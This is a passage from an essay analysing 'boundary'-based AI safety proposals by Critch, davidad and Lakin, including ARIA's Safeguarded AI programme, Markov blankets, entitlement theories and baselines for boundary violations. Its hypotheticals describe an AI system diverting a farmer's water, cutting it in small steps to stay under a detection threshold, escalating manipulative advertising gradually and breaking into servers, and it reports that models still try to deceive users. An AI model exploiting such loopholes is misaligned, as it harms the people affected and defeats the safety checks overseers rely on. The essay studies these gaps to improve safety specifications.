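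Safeguarded AI received the most money of any project connected with the idea. It is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, and ARIA's *Funded projects* gives its budget as £59m. davidad led it for almost three years. Its original aim, close to that of the Open Agency Architecture, was to show that powerful AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" checking what it was allowed to do. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that the programme changed course because every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He saw little point in paying a team to develop specialised AI for the programme's tools when general models would soon be able to use them. The programme moved £18m from that work into the tools themselves.

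davidad then handed the programme to Nora Ammann, as ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports, and became a technical adviser. The current plan, which Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), set out in May, is for large groups of AI agents to produce software and other designs along with proofs that they are correct, starting with cybersecurity. The programme ends in 2027. Respect for the boundaries of people is not among its stated aims, though someone could presumably use its tools to write down such a rule.

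Two details of Ammann's plan show how far the programme has moved from its original promise. As an example of a safety specification, she gives an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", which is an explicit baseline. She also wants research on how to elicit and combine the preferences of the people a specification affects, since somebody has to choose the acceptable level of risk. Boundaries were supposed to make much of that research unnecessary.

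davidad's own views have changed even more. In Alfour and davidad, in *Is there a natural abstraction of good?* (2026), he argues that the leading language models have grasped a concept of what it means to be good that goes beyond copying human values. He therefore thinks that getting AI systems to behave well is much easier than he had believed. Gabriel Alfour disagrees. He doubts that anyone, human or machine, has found such a concept, and points out that the models still regularly try to deceive him. davidad grants that they do, and answers that a student can understand calculus and still make mistakes in an exam.

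He develops the view in a second dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad, 2026). He puts the remaining risk at 5 to 8 per cent, which he still considers unacceptable. He now thinks that natural language is the most effective way for humans to tell AI systems how to behave. He also says that treating individuals as non-overlapping is only a useful approximation, and that all value and meaning come from the overlap between systems.

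This doesn't show that he has rejected boundaries. He expects independent minds to agree on a principle of non-coercion, and he still works on formal verification. But much of the appeal of a short list of prohibitions was that the first powerful AI systems would not need to understand human values in full. Someone who believes that AI systems already understand goodness fairly well has less reason to want the list. And if individuals are only an approximation, so is a prohibition on crossing the boundaries between them.

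Boundaries have remained more central to Critch's thinking. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), he asks which moral verdicts a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on if each were trying to give the same answer as the others. He says he looked for ordinary English words for moving things through boundaries and found that "stealing" means taking something out of someone else's boundary. He thinks this makes the rule against stealing simple enough for very different agents to agree on.

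The definition works well for a kidney. For an apartment or a spring, we can't say where the boundary is without answering the same question the libertarian had to answer about property. To tell whether the AI system stole Ana's water, we first have to know whether the water was inside her boundary while it was still running through her neighbour's land.

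## Can cause and effect alone show whose boundary counts and how far it reaches?

If an observer recorded everything that happened on both plots for a year and looked for the place where Ana stops and the rest of the world begins, the data would show several such places.

We can simplify Ana's water supply to a chain of six quantities: the rainfall, the flow at the spring, the flow across the neighbour's plot, the water in Ana's field, her harvest, and the state of her body. Each depends only on the one before it, so every quantity between the two ends is a Markov blanket. Once the observer knows how much water is in the field, she learns nothing more about the harvest from the rain gauge, and once she knows the harvest, she learns nothing more about Ana's body from the water in the field. Ana's boundary could therefore lie at the harvest, in the field, on the neighbour's plot or at the spring,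 since all four pass the statistical test equally well.

The choice of boundary decides whether the AI system's channel counts as a violation. Critch doesn't discuss a case like this, but his formula for infiltration applies directly. Suppose the flow is otherwise steady and, as far as the observer knows, the system is equally likely to dig or not. If the boundary lies at the harvest, the digging affects Ana's body only through what she has to eat, so infiltration is zero. If the boundary lies at the spring, the water on the neighbour's plot is part of Ana's inside. The digging changes that inside without acting through the spring, so infiltration is 1 bit.

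Critch requires a blanket whose inside also makes decisions that maintain the boundary. That excludes many silly boundaries. But Ana mends her ditches and decides when to irrigate, and the farm survives because she does, so Ana and her field together probably qualify. The neighbour, the AI system and their stretch of the stream may well qualify as a unit too.

### The variables come first

The idea that Markov blankets mark the real edges of living things comes mostly from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. His free energy principle describes anything that persists as behaving as if it minimises surprise, and uses a Markov blanket to separate that thing from its surroundings. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues accept blankets as a statistical tool but doubt that they can show where an organism ends.

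They examine a simulation in which Friston let particles drift in a fluid until they formed a blob with something like a membrane. To find the blanket, he recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, labelled the eight most densely connected ones as the inside, and traced the variables around them. The particles also pushed each other by Newtonian forces, which Friston left out without giving a reason. He also had to choose the inside before he could look for the blanket, and a different choice would have given a different blanket.

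Their clearest example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spine fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, when the brain sends a command to the same neurons. By the usual definition, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. If we take the brain's command as the inside, the hammer belongs to the blanket, because it is another cause of the neurons' firing. The hammer does carry information about the command, since if the neurons fired without a hammer tap, the brain probably sent the command. But nobody thinks the doctor's hammer is part of the patient's boundary. In a more detailed model that included the stretched tendon, the tendon would take the hammer's place in the blanket, though nothing about the patient or the doctor would have changed.

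Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that philosophical claims drawn from blankets depend mostly on extra premises. They aren't writing about ethics, but their complaint closely resembles Bruenig's about aggression. In both cases, a term that sounds like a finding depends on a choice someone has already made.

Researchers who defend the free energy principle now grant much of this. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, write that a blanket shows only one possible way of dividing a system in two, and the number of possible divisions grows exponentially. Information theory alone can't pick among them, so they add a principle of parsimony and prefer the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system. They tested an algorithm based on this principle on Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. It most often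 labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. Its next most common answer made the still balls the boundary between the object and the environment. Both answers match ways people see the toy, which Beck and Ramstead count as a success. They say that a good label is useful for prediction and needn't have any deeper significance.

Parsimony is a sensible rule for physics, and it would probably identify human bodies reliably, since it is hard to predict much about a village without treating each villager as a unit. It is less clear why parsimony should determine who controls a stream, since the simplest description of the valley might treat Ana's farm and the neighbour's as one irrigation system.

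In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke (2025) wrote a program that looks for agents in unlabelled data. It groups variables that carry information about one another, tests whether each group has a blanket, and tries again with fewer groups if the test fails. Real boundaries leak, so the test allows some leftover information, up to a threshold that someone has to set. When simulated agents shared resources, the program quickly joined them into a single agent. It also counted several separate solar panels as one agent because they all responded to the sun in the same way.

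Zarncke considers these results reasonable given what the program measures, and adds that the program can't yet find agents in real-world data. A better version might separate agents that share resources. But if the program joins Ana and the AI system into one agent because they share a stream, there is no boundary between them for the system to cross. Its diversion of the water would count as a rearrangement within that agent, and the dispute would not appear in the results.

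Measuring boundaries by degree leaves a milder form of the same difficulty. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no blanket with a number between 0 and 1 at each point in space, which measures how independent the inside and outside are there. This is probably more realistic, but to use it in a safety rule, someone must still set the threshold of independence that counts as a boundary.

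### Demski's objection and its withdrawal

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski once thought he had a simpler reason why blankets couldn't mark agents. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, he presents an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. The argument uses a model of the world with one variable for each place at each moment. A rock that never moves always occupies the same places, so we can draw a blanket around it in advance. A woman who turns left if she hears a dog and right if she doesn't has no fixed set of places, so any blanket drawn in advance will either leave her out some of the time or include a lot of empty road. We could instead give the model a variable for "wherever she is now", but then we have already specified where the agent is and no longer need the blanket to find her.

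Demski later added a note that the argument makes an unnecessary assumption. The researcher John Wentworth had pointed out that blanket variables don't have to be fixed places, but can be anything we can calculate from the state of the world, such as the temperature of the woman's skin, wherever she is. Lakin recorded an earlier conversation with Demski in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, and notes there that three other alignment researchers disagreed strongly with the criticism. Even in that conversation, Demski saw no fundamental reason why a mathematical definition of respecting another agent's boundary couldn't exist, and he said he would like to find one.

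So the objection doesn't refute blankets. Eisenstat was fairly satisfied with Wentworth's answer, but thought that blankets built this way might lose some useful properties. Demski guesses that these include the causal properties, which Critch needs to define an agent's inputs and outputs.

Letting a boundary use any quantity that we can calculate from the state of the world creates another problem, which the discussion doesn't mention. The boundary could then use "the flow in whichever channel Ana has a right to", which we can calculate given a theory of rights and a record of who did what. That variable is as mathematically valid as skin temperature, and so is the neighbour's version.

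### Finding agents by experiment

An observer can also intervene. DeepMind (2022) described a method that defines agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. To test whether Ana is an agent, we might secretly connect her sluice gate to a different field and see whether she stops opening it. A rock rolling downhill would not adjust in this way. This method improves on looking for correlations because it tests for adaptation, which distinguishes an agent from a mere lump of matter with an edge.

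But the result still depends on the variables the experimenter starts with. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) quotes the method's developers as saying so. The paper argues more generally that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. It borrows an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person uses a stick to act on things and to feel them. Depending on the activity, the stick may belong with the person or with the surroundings.

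*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this conclusion makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, when it should be a property of the system. The paper proposes that systems process information in three increasingly demanding ways and that only systems capable of the most demanding one can have agency.

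Suppose the objection is right and there is a fact about which systems are agents. Ana is then an agent whatever anybody thinks of her, which is a gain for the boundary proposals. But that fact doesn't settle whether her ditch belongs to her as the stick belongs to its user, because the neighbour's AI system may use the same ditch with equal skill.

### Which agents to protect

Even a perfect detector would find too many agents. In Ana's valley it might find Ana, her neighbour, a fox, the bacteria in Ana's gut, and perhaps the village council. A rule that protected all their boundaries equally would forbid antibiotics. If the detector looked only for blankets, the rule would also protect fires, since Beck and Ramstead's algorithm draws a boundary around the flame on a burning fuse.

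In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin proposes specifying a minimal membrane for each agent or moral patient (a being whose interests matter for their own sake) that "humanity values". davidad selects in a similar way. The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes an early phrase of his about defending the boundaries of "existing sentient beings". In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he agrees that he mainly means humans, and to some degree animals, plants and perhaps institutions. He expects people to help build the world model in which these beings appear, so he doesn't rely on the mathematics alone to pick them out.

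This brings back a theory of value, though a short one. "Every living human counts" is a moral claim, and slaveholding societies organised themselves around denying it. If "humanity values" only described what people happen to care about, an AI system trained in such a society would have protected the owner's membrane and ignored the slave's. Lakin surely doesn't intend that, so the phrase must refer to what people ought to value or to a list that someone fixed in advance.

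Still, knowing that Ana counts is far easier than knowing what would make her life go well. Nearly everyone now accepts that every adult human counts, and designers could specify that without learning anyone's preferences. The contact rule in Grab World relied on a similar agreement when it assigned each person a body. For ordinary adults, then, deciding whose boundary counts is a fairly small problem for the proposals.

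The problem is worse in less settled cases. A commenter on davidad's dialogue asks when a fetus gets its own boundary. People who disagree about abortion could agree on every measurement of how blood, oxygen and hormones pass between the fetus and the woman carrying it. People could also agree about how a chimpanzee or an AI system processes information and still disagree about whether an outsider must respect its boundary.

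### Destroying someone's food

The comments under Lakin's post contain a sharper test. One commenter asks whether it is "piercing" to destroy all of a person's food sources without touching her body. (The same list of questions includes withholding a cure and sealing a house in concrete, which depend more on what the act is compared with.)

Lakin replies that the answer depends on how far out we can find the membranes. If they extend to property rights, they could cover the food. A commenter partly agrees but points out that most people's food sources are a farmer's property, not their own.

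If membranes follow property, the people who own the least have the smallest membranes. Ana is a farmer, so on Lakin's answer the lettuces in her field may be inside her membrane. Suppose a hundred villagers live on those lettuces and own no land. When the AI system diverts the spring and the crop dies, the system has pierced at most one membrane, Ana's, and the villagers go hungry with theirs intact. A century ago, Hale described people in this position, for whom every piece of food belonged to somebody else.

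Ana's own protection is also uncertain. The lettuces are hers, but the system touches only water on its owner's land, and Lakin's answer covers that water only if Ana has a property right in it. To decide whether she does, we have to go back to the table of theories about natural resources and choose a theory.

davidad answers the food question differently. He thinks that destroying the food is almost surely not a crossing. For that reason he would add sustenance and a hospitable atmosphere to clean water on the list of goals that designers specify separately.

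This is the better answer for the villagers, because it protects people who own nothing. It also keeps the definition of a boundary simple, since a field doesn't have to count as part of somebody's body. But people's entitlements then depend on the list of goals instead of the boundary. If every human must have enough to eat, then everyone has a claim to sustenance, and someone has to supply it. The system could kill Ana's crop and have groceries delivered to her every week, so she would have water and sustenance but lose her farm. This result is closest to a respectable theory of resources that lets anyone take what they like provided others keep an adequate share. davidad's goals could be written to demand more than that, but someone would still have to choose what people are entitled to.

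A purely causal rule based on survival seems right for a cell, but it treats Ana and her neighbour's crops alike. Another commenter asks whether a virus violates a cell's boundary. Cells often take in viruses, just as they take in nutrients, and the commenter can't see how to distinguish the two without mentioning the cell's preferences. Critch's definition suggests an answer, because nutrients help keep the cell and its boundary going while the virus may end them. By the same test, the spring helps Ana keep going as nutrients help the cell, and it does the same for the neighbour's crops.

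### Too narrow or too wide

Another commenter under Lakin's post turns such cases into a general dilemma. The commenter suspects that, for any definition of a membrane, critics can easily describe ways to torture or destroy an agent without piercing it, show that similar agents can't all have such membranes, or both. If the membrane surrounds the body, someone can be starved without anyone piercing it. If it is large enough to prevent every harm, it would overlap with everybody else's, and people would constantly pierce one another's membranes. We would then excuse most of these crossings by saying that people implicitly consent to them, and the membrane would no longer help us decide which acts are acceptable.

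The same discussion gives a nastier example of a harm that crosses no membrane. Bob wants to hurt Steve, so he uses what he remembers about Steve to create minds that Steve would care about, and he makes them suffer. Bob never tells Steve, so nothing reaches Steve's inside, but many people would say Bob has wronged him as well as the minds. We could extend Steve's membrane to cover everyone he cares about, but each of those minds presumably has a membrane of its own. If one of them later wants to do something that would grieve Steve, the two membranes conflict.

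Another commenter rightly objects that nobody has proved the dilemma for all possible membranes. It is a conjecture supported by examples. Simple arithmetic shows how it works when membranes are wide. Suppose the spring gives 10 units of water a day, Ana's crop needs 8, and the neighbour's crop needs 6. If each farmer's membrane includes the water that the crop needs, the two membranes together require 14 units, so no AI system can respect both.

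Philosophers of rights call this the problem of compossibility. Hillel Steiner, who made the idea central to *An Essay on Rights* (1994), calls a set of rights compossible if everyone can fulfil all the corresponding duties at once. He thinks a set that fails this test can't be correct, because people would sometimes be unable to avoid wronging somebody. He therefore favours rights that work like property. If no two rights cover the same part of the world at the same time, their duties can't conflict.

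For the spring, compossibility requires Ana's and the neighbour's shares to total no more than 10 units. Ana could have 8 and the neighbour 2, or each could have 5, or Ana could have nothing. The test excludes the pair of wide membranes but permits all these divisions. Steiner knew that it couldn't choose among them, and used a separate principle that everyone has a claim to an equal share of natural resources. Someone else could combine the same test with a rule of first possession.

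So there is a third option, in which boundaries reach beyond the skin without colliding, as the boundaries between farms usually do. But drawing them means dividing up what several people need, which is the job of an entitlement theory. Definitions based on information flow help very little, because the 10 units flow the same way until somebody decides to redirect them.

### Borrowing the lines from law

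A commenter on davidad's dialogue suggests that designers might avoid writing their own theory by building AI systems to match the boundaries that the law currently protects. Some boundaries, such as the edge of a body, may have a single natural location. For others, such as property or the territory of a town, people have to choose among several possibilities, and culture, custom and local law have already narrowed the choice.

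In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that designers should make AI agents comply with a broad set of laws, even when the person giving the orders wants them to do something illegal. An AI system that followed property law would respect legal property boundaries, though their proposal isn't about membranes.

Law has advantages as a source of boundaries. People can look it up, courts settle conflicting claims, and legislatures can change it when enough voters dislike the result. No one has to trust an AI company's view of who deserves the water. Law may be the most practical choice for a system that will act among people who disagree about justice.

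However, the law that applies to Ana's spring depends on where she lives. In much of the eastern United States, owners of land along a stream share the right to make reasonable use of it. In much of the west, the first person to put the water to beneficial use has priority. Water that seeps underground has often had even weaker protection. In *Mayor of Bradford v Pickles* (1895), a landowner planned works on his own land that would reduce the supply to the city's springs. The city argued that he only wanted to force it to buy him out. The House of Lords held that he was free to take the water, whatever his motive. An AI system managing his land could have dried out the springs without breaking that law.

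Even where property lines are certain, legal scholars disagree about how strongly to protect them. A review at Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, describes an article whose authors would protect the home more strongly than the edge of a parcel of land. They think protecting every part of a property equally would bring too many small, harmless intrusions to court, citing drones and shifting shorelines as examples. An AI system that borrows property lines would therefore need information about how strongly to protect each line as well as where it runs.

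A proposal that borrows its boundaries from the law still relies on a theory of entitlement, namely the law's. It also inherits the law's injustices. In the American South before the Civil War, a system that followed the law would have counted a runaway slave as property inside the owner's boundary. Designers could exclude laws that violate basic rights, but they would need an account of basic rights that didn't come from the law.

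### Passwords and permission

Computer systems seem better suited to boundaries, because engineers build them deliberately and can inspect them. *Agent membranes and causal distance* (Lakin, 2024) describes a computer that gives each process access only to the resources it needs and enforces this with encryption. Lakin calls this arrangement a computational membrane. Unlike the edge of Ana's farm, it consists of keys and permissions that a program can check.

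Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's servers. The natural complaint is that its access was unauthorised. This is a claim about entitlement, because "unauthorised" means that nobody with the right to grant access had granted it.

Information flow doesn't show whose boundary counts or how far it reaches. A thief with an employee's stolen password can send the same data as the employee would, and the server will let both in. A security tester may force her way through a firewall using the same code as a criminal, but the owner has hired her to try. Fred, the landlord in Ikeda's example, may keep a key to the apartment throughout Wilma's lease, and it opens the door whether or not he is entitled to walk in.

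The permission settings don't settle the question either. If an administrator leaves a private database open by mistake, the system will admit anyone, although the owner never agreed to that. An AI agent that assumed every open port gave it permission to enter would respect the computational membrane and still take data it had no right to.

Depending on entitlement causes less trouble here than at the spring. Everyone usually agrees who runs a server and who may hand out accounts, so an AI agent that is unsure can ask that person. Ana and her neighbour have no such person to ask, because they disagree about who may give permission.

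## Compared with what does an act count as crossing a boundary?

Suppose a judge settles the entitlement question between Ana and her neighbour by ruling that Ana's water supply lies inside Ana's boundary, and both farmers accept the ruling. We still can't tell whether a particular act by the AI system crosses that boundary until we know what to compare the act's result with. The flow varies from week to week even without the system, and the system may already have changed it several times.

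davidad has given the most exact answer so far, in a comment on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. The reader who asked about destroying someone's food had listed seven awkward cases and wanted to know which of them counted as piercing a membrane. davidad replied with a definition and a verdict on each. The verdicts are brief and several are only "probably", but they make clearer than the definition does which comparisons he had in mind.

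### A rise in prediction error

The definition uses three models of the same events. The concrete model is a detailed physical account of the world. In the abstract model, which is much simpler, a person has an inside, and the outside affects it only through her senses. The augmented model uses the same simplified quantities as the abstract one but may include any influence across the boundary that improves its predictions. An act pierces the boundary if the abstract model's prediction error rises relative to the augmented model's and, according to the concrete model, this rise would not have happened without the act.

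The augmented model keeps mere unpredictability from counting as a violation. If a woman decides something by tossing a coin, both models predict her equally badly, so the gap between them is zero. If someone slips a drug into her blood, the abstract model mispredicts her behavior, but the augmented model can include the drug, so a gap appears.

One of the seven cases is enclosing a house in concrete with its owner inside. davidad thinks this probably pierces the owner's boundary, because people can typically walk from where they are to nearby streets. Some invented numbers show how the definition gives this result. Suppose the abstract model assigns a 90 per cent chance to the man going out each morning, and until now he has gone out that often. Both models predict his mornings equally well, so the gap is zero. After the concrete sets, he never goes out. The abstract model assigned only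 a 10 per cent chance to that, so each morning at home adds −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits, of surprise. The augmented model can include the concrete and makes no error, so the gap rises to 3.3 bits a morning.

This calculation compares the man's situation both with the world in which nobody poured the concrete and with the typical life that the abstract model describes, in which people walk out of their houses.

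Theories of harm contain a similar pair of comparisons. According to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), an event harms someone only if she ends up worse off than in an alternative outcome and also worse off than some default level of well-being. The formal definition takes the default as given. The paper leaves the choice of default to its discussion of examples, where choosing one is more complicated. davidad measures prediction error instead of well-being, so he doesn't have to say what is good for the man, but he still needs a default, which he takes from typical life.

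In some milder cases, davidad also uses typical life as the baseline. He thinks giving someone free food is probably not a violation, as long as she has the typical amount of control over whether to accept it. Distracting her by talking is probably not a violation either, but a sound could be if it did damage or went beyond the conditions in which people's senses normally operate. In reply to the same question, Lakin says that people should usually just become less distractible, but that society has agreed that nobody may blow an airhorn in someone's ear. He adds that he no longer wants to treat piercing as necessarily objective. That is a large concession, since the original attraction of boundaries was that different observers could agree on them.

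### More concrete

davidad qualifies his verdict on the house. If the man is already effectively imprisoned, adding more concrete creates no additional prediction error. In the invented numbers, the gap is 3.3 bits a morning with the new concrete and 3.3 bits without it, so whoever pours it has pierced nothing.

This has some merit. The man lost his freedom when somebody else built the first wall, and the later builder took away no movement that he still had. The definition also catches some versions of the case in which the later builder is less innocent. If the man was due for release on Friday, or the old wall was about to crumble, he would have walked out but for the new concrete, and the error from that day on counts against the later builder.

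If nobody was going to release him, however, he would be in prison even without the new concrete. The definition therefore treats his existing confinement as the normal case, much as comparison with the usual beatings makes a conditional reprieve for Nozick's slave look like an offer. This happens even though the abstract model describes a free man. By the model's standard, something is still wrong with his life, but no new act is blamed for it.

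The definition also has trouble when two AI systems seal the same house on the same night, each with enough concrete to trap the man inside by itself. If either system had not acted, he would still be trapped, so by the definition neither has pierced his boundary, though together they have walled him in. The definition relies on what philosophers call the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause only if the result would not have happened without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* criticises the standard comparative account of harm for considering only causes that pass this test. davidad could adopt a better theory of causation without changing much else, and it would probably catch both systems. It wouldn't change the verdict on someone who adds concrete years later, because that concrete arrived too late to confine anyone. To condemn that act, we would have to compare it with a world in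 which somebody had let the man out, as they should have.

### Withholding a cure

davidad says that withholding a cure from a dying person is definitely not a boundary violation, because failing to do something beneficial has no counterfactual impact. A commenter asks whether he is sure even if the disease is about to violate the person's boundary and the cure would prevent it.

The doubt is reasonable. A disease that destroys the patient's organs will presumably make the abstract model's predictions much worse, and sharing the cure would prevent that, so the error is higher if I keep the cure than if I share it. We reach davidad's verdict only if we stipulate that "without the act" means a world in which I do nothing. Keeping the cure is doing nothing, so the difference is then zero whatever happens to the patient.

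*Counterfactual harm* (2022) makes this stipulation explicit. Its definition of harm requires the user to specify a default action, just as measuring the effect of a medical treatment requires specifying what the treatment is compared with. The default need not be doing nothing. The paper also explains that people overlook the need for a default because the context of the question "was that harmful?" has often already implied one.

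The choice of baseline matters most where an agent already has a routine. If a nurse who gives a patient insulin every morning stays in her chair one day, she has had no impact compared with doing nothing, but she has nearly killed the patient compared with doing her usual rounds. Similarly, suppose the AI system opens a sluice for Ana at six each morning and one day leaves it shut. Its designers could use inaction as the baseline, as some designers of impact measures do, or they could use the system's routine or what it ought to do. Ana's field dries out whichever they choose, but only under the inaction baseline does the system count as not having crossed a boundary.

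davidad has a good reason for leaving omissions out. If failing to help counted as piercing, an AI system would violate the boundary of every sick person whom it could have cured and didn't. A prohibition that a system can satisfy by staying still is far easier to write down and check. But that advantage fades once people depend on the system, and then "doing nothing" could mean either leaving the gate alone or carrying on as before.

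### The weak point

Two of the seven cases concern advertising. In one, I offer you a bad trade, knowing that you will accept it because of an advertisement you have just seen. davidad says this is definitely not a violation, since I exploit a tendency that I did nothing to corrupt. In the other, I show you the advertisement myself, and he says this is "maybe" a violation. The advertisement doesn't pierce your boundary if its effect fits the typical pattern of human interactions, but it does if it is an unprecedented superstimulus, meaning one that affects people far more strongly than anything they normally meet. He adds that the advertising we are already used to is "pretty bad", and calls this a weak point of the concept.

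What counts as piercing therefore depends on how much manipulation people have put up with in the past. In a country where advertising had been illegal until last week, the same advertisement would be much more likely to count. One company's AI system could also spend years using advertisements no worse than usual to build a habit in customers, and another company's system could then exploit that habit. Taken together, davidad's two verdicts imply that neither system would have pierced anything, even if the customers lost their savings.

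He suggests two additions. One is to ban autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. AI systems of about human ability would examine each proposed action and reject any they could interpret as a meaningful message. The other is a test for deception, which would require modelling people's mental states as beliefs about the world. davidad concedes that such a model isn't fully accurate scientifically. A commenter thinks the communication ban is probably impractical, because countries already use such systems as weapons in economic competition.

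A commenter on Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* had considered the even more drastic option of taking in nothing from outside for a very long time. The commenter reasoned that this might be the only responsible course in a superintelligent environment, because people don't understand their own minds well enough to rule out attacks through the senses. Cutting off messages needs no standard of typical influence, but it would stop Ana from hearing that the spring was poisoned.

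### The second diversion

We can apply the definition to the spring, assuming that the designers followed the judge's ruling and included Ana's supply in the abstract model. (Without the ruling, davidad would probably deal with water through his separate list of goals.) Suppose the flow has been 10 units a day. The AI system diverts half of it, and Ana switches to a crop that needs less water. A few years later, the system diverts another unit, leaving her with 4.

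To keep the arithmetic simple, let the prediction error be the square of the difference between the expected and actual flow, and let the augmented model make no error. The designers ignore any rise in error of less than 5, so an ordinary dry week doesn't count. The table gives the change in error for a model that still expects the original flow and for one that has learned to expect the flow Ana received after the first diversion.

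| Act | Model expects 10 units | Model expects 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| The second diversion (5 to 4 units) | Error rises by 11: a crossing | Error rises by 1: no crossing |
| Giving all the water back (4 to 10 units) | Error falls by 36: no crossing | Error rises by 24: a crossing |

Whether the second diversion counts as a violation depends on whether the model of Ana's normal life already includes the first. The bottom row shows a worse problem. Once the model has learned the reduced flow, an AI system that restored Ana's water would pierce her boundary. By the same reasoning, if the model had learned that the walled-in man never goes out, breaking down the wall would violate his boundary. This is a status-quo baseline, because the definition protects the result of the earlier wrong from anyone who tries to undo it.

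davidad's comment leaves open whether the model learns in this way, but a model that never learned would soon predict people badly.

### Change in small steps

A system can exploit this learning without making a conspicuous change. Suppose the model classifies a year's flow as typical if it is within 10 per cent of the previous year's, and the AI system takes 5 per cent of whatever Ana has left each year. Every cut stays within the typical range. After five years, she has about 7.7 of the original 10 units, which is less than the 8 her first crop needed. After fourteen, she has less than half of the original flow. Comparing each year's flow with what it would have been without that year's cut doesn't help much, because that baseline still includes all the earlier cuts.

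The same could happen to a person's attention. An AI system that made its messages slightly more compelling every month might never show anyone an unprecedented stimulus, because the previous month's messages would always have been almost as compelling.

But the model should include some gradual changes. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* points out that a person has no boundary before conception and acquires a full one gradually, perhaps by age 10, 15 or 20, and that a dying person may lose agency over several years. A model based on a toddler's control over his movements would be useless for protecting him at twenty. The commenter also describes two people locked in a tiny closet, who can't keep any personal space however much they respect each other. They need boundaries that suit the closet, because under a model of life outside it, every movement of an elbow would count as an intrusion.

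So the model must adjust to some changes and not to others. Prediction error can't determine which, because a child growing up and a farmer gradually losing her water both look like slow changes in what we should expect.

### Repairing the baseline

Designers could freeze the abstract model at some date. In the example of the shrinking flow, a model that always expected within 10 per cent of the original 10 units would detect the AI system's crossing in the third year, when the flow falls to about 8.6. But in choosing a date, the designers judge that conditions on that date deserved protection. If they choose last year, they protect the system's earlier cuts. If they choose the year before the system arrived, they protect Ana. If they choose a date before her grandfather dug the first ditch, Ana may be the intruder. For someone born into slavery, no date in his life gives the right answer.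 A frozen model also treats welcome changes as departures, so a doctor who fits an old man with his first hearing aid might count as crossing his boundary.

Instead of history, the model could describe healthy human functioning, meaning what people can do when they are uninjured, rested and free to move. Each beating of a slave would then depart from the model, even if the slave were beaten every morning. In the debate about coercion, Serena Olsaretti's account comes closest to this. According to Kiener, she holds that a threat is coercive if carrying it out would make someone unacceptably worse off, judged by an objective list of needs, and she regards this baseline as morally neutral. How much sleep a person needs may be a neutral fact, but it is a moral judgement that others must not deprive her of it. Some decisions about what health includes are also moral judgements. For example, many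 deaf people don't regard deafness as a defect. A baseline of healthy functioning also gives Ana less than she wants, because she can be healthy without a farm.

This repair doesn't change the verdict on the prisoner either. In the example with the concrete, the model was already of a free and healthy man, and the extra concrete still added no error. To reach a different verdict, the designers have to change both the model of typical life and the counterfactual world in which the act doesn't happen.

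One way to do that comes from Zimmerman's theory of coercive offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a destitute person on an island to whom an employer offers work for barely enough to live on. The offer is better than destitution. But if the employer keeps her there by preventing anyone from building a boat, Zimmerman compares the offer with the life she would have had without that interference. Applied to the spring, his baseline removes the system's own earlier diversion, so we compare Ana's 4 units with 10 instead of 5. Under the same baseline, a jailer who comes back to add more concrete also crosses a boundary.

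This comparison assumes that each agent is responsible for its own past interference but may take everyone else's as given. If another company's AI system made the first diversion, the baseline goes back to 5 units. If the neighbour replaces his system with a newer version, someone has to decide whether the new version is responsible for what the old one did. Even so, I expect that combining healthy functioning with Zimmerman's baseline would handle most injuries and imprisonments better than using typical life as the baseline.

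The designers could also ask each person which model of their normal life they endorse. A monk may endorse one in which he rarely leaves his cell, and a patient may endorse one in which a surgeon cuts into her body. This would extend Critch's view that a crossing is not a violation if it accords with the agent's own decision rule. But it adds the judgement that a person's view of her normal life has authority over what others may do. That is hard to accept without limits, since Ana might endorse a model in which all the water is hers.

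We would also have to decide when to ask people what they endorse. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people construct their preferences partly through interaction, and that AI systems increasingly shape what people value and endorse. Someone who has used a manipulative app for five years may sincerely endorse the habits it gave her. Designers could accept only endorsements formed without undue influence, but then they would need a standard for how much influence is acceptable, and davidad's definition had no good one in the advertising cases. Asking people also means relying on their preferences again, which boundaries were supposed to make unnecessary.

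### Infiltration without a comparison world

Critch's infiltration avoids many of these choices because it measures how much a person actually depends on the outside. It doesn't require anyone to imagine what would have happened without a particular act, or to describe a typical life.

A short calculation, which neither Critch nor davidad gives, shows how the two measures are related. If we measure prediction error in bits of surprise and consider only influences on the person's thoughts and actions, the average gap between davidad's abstract and augmented models is

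gap = infiltration + departure

where departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how the person actually behaves, given her present thoughts, actions and perceptions, and how the abstract model expects her to behave. If designers keep refitting the abstract model to her actual behaviour, departure falls to zero and only infiltration is left. If they keep the model fixed, departure remains, and with it the question of which life the model should describe.

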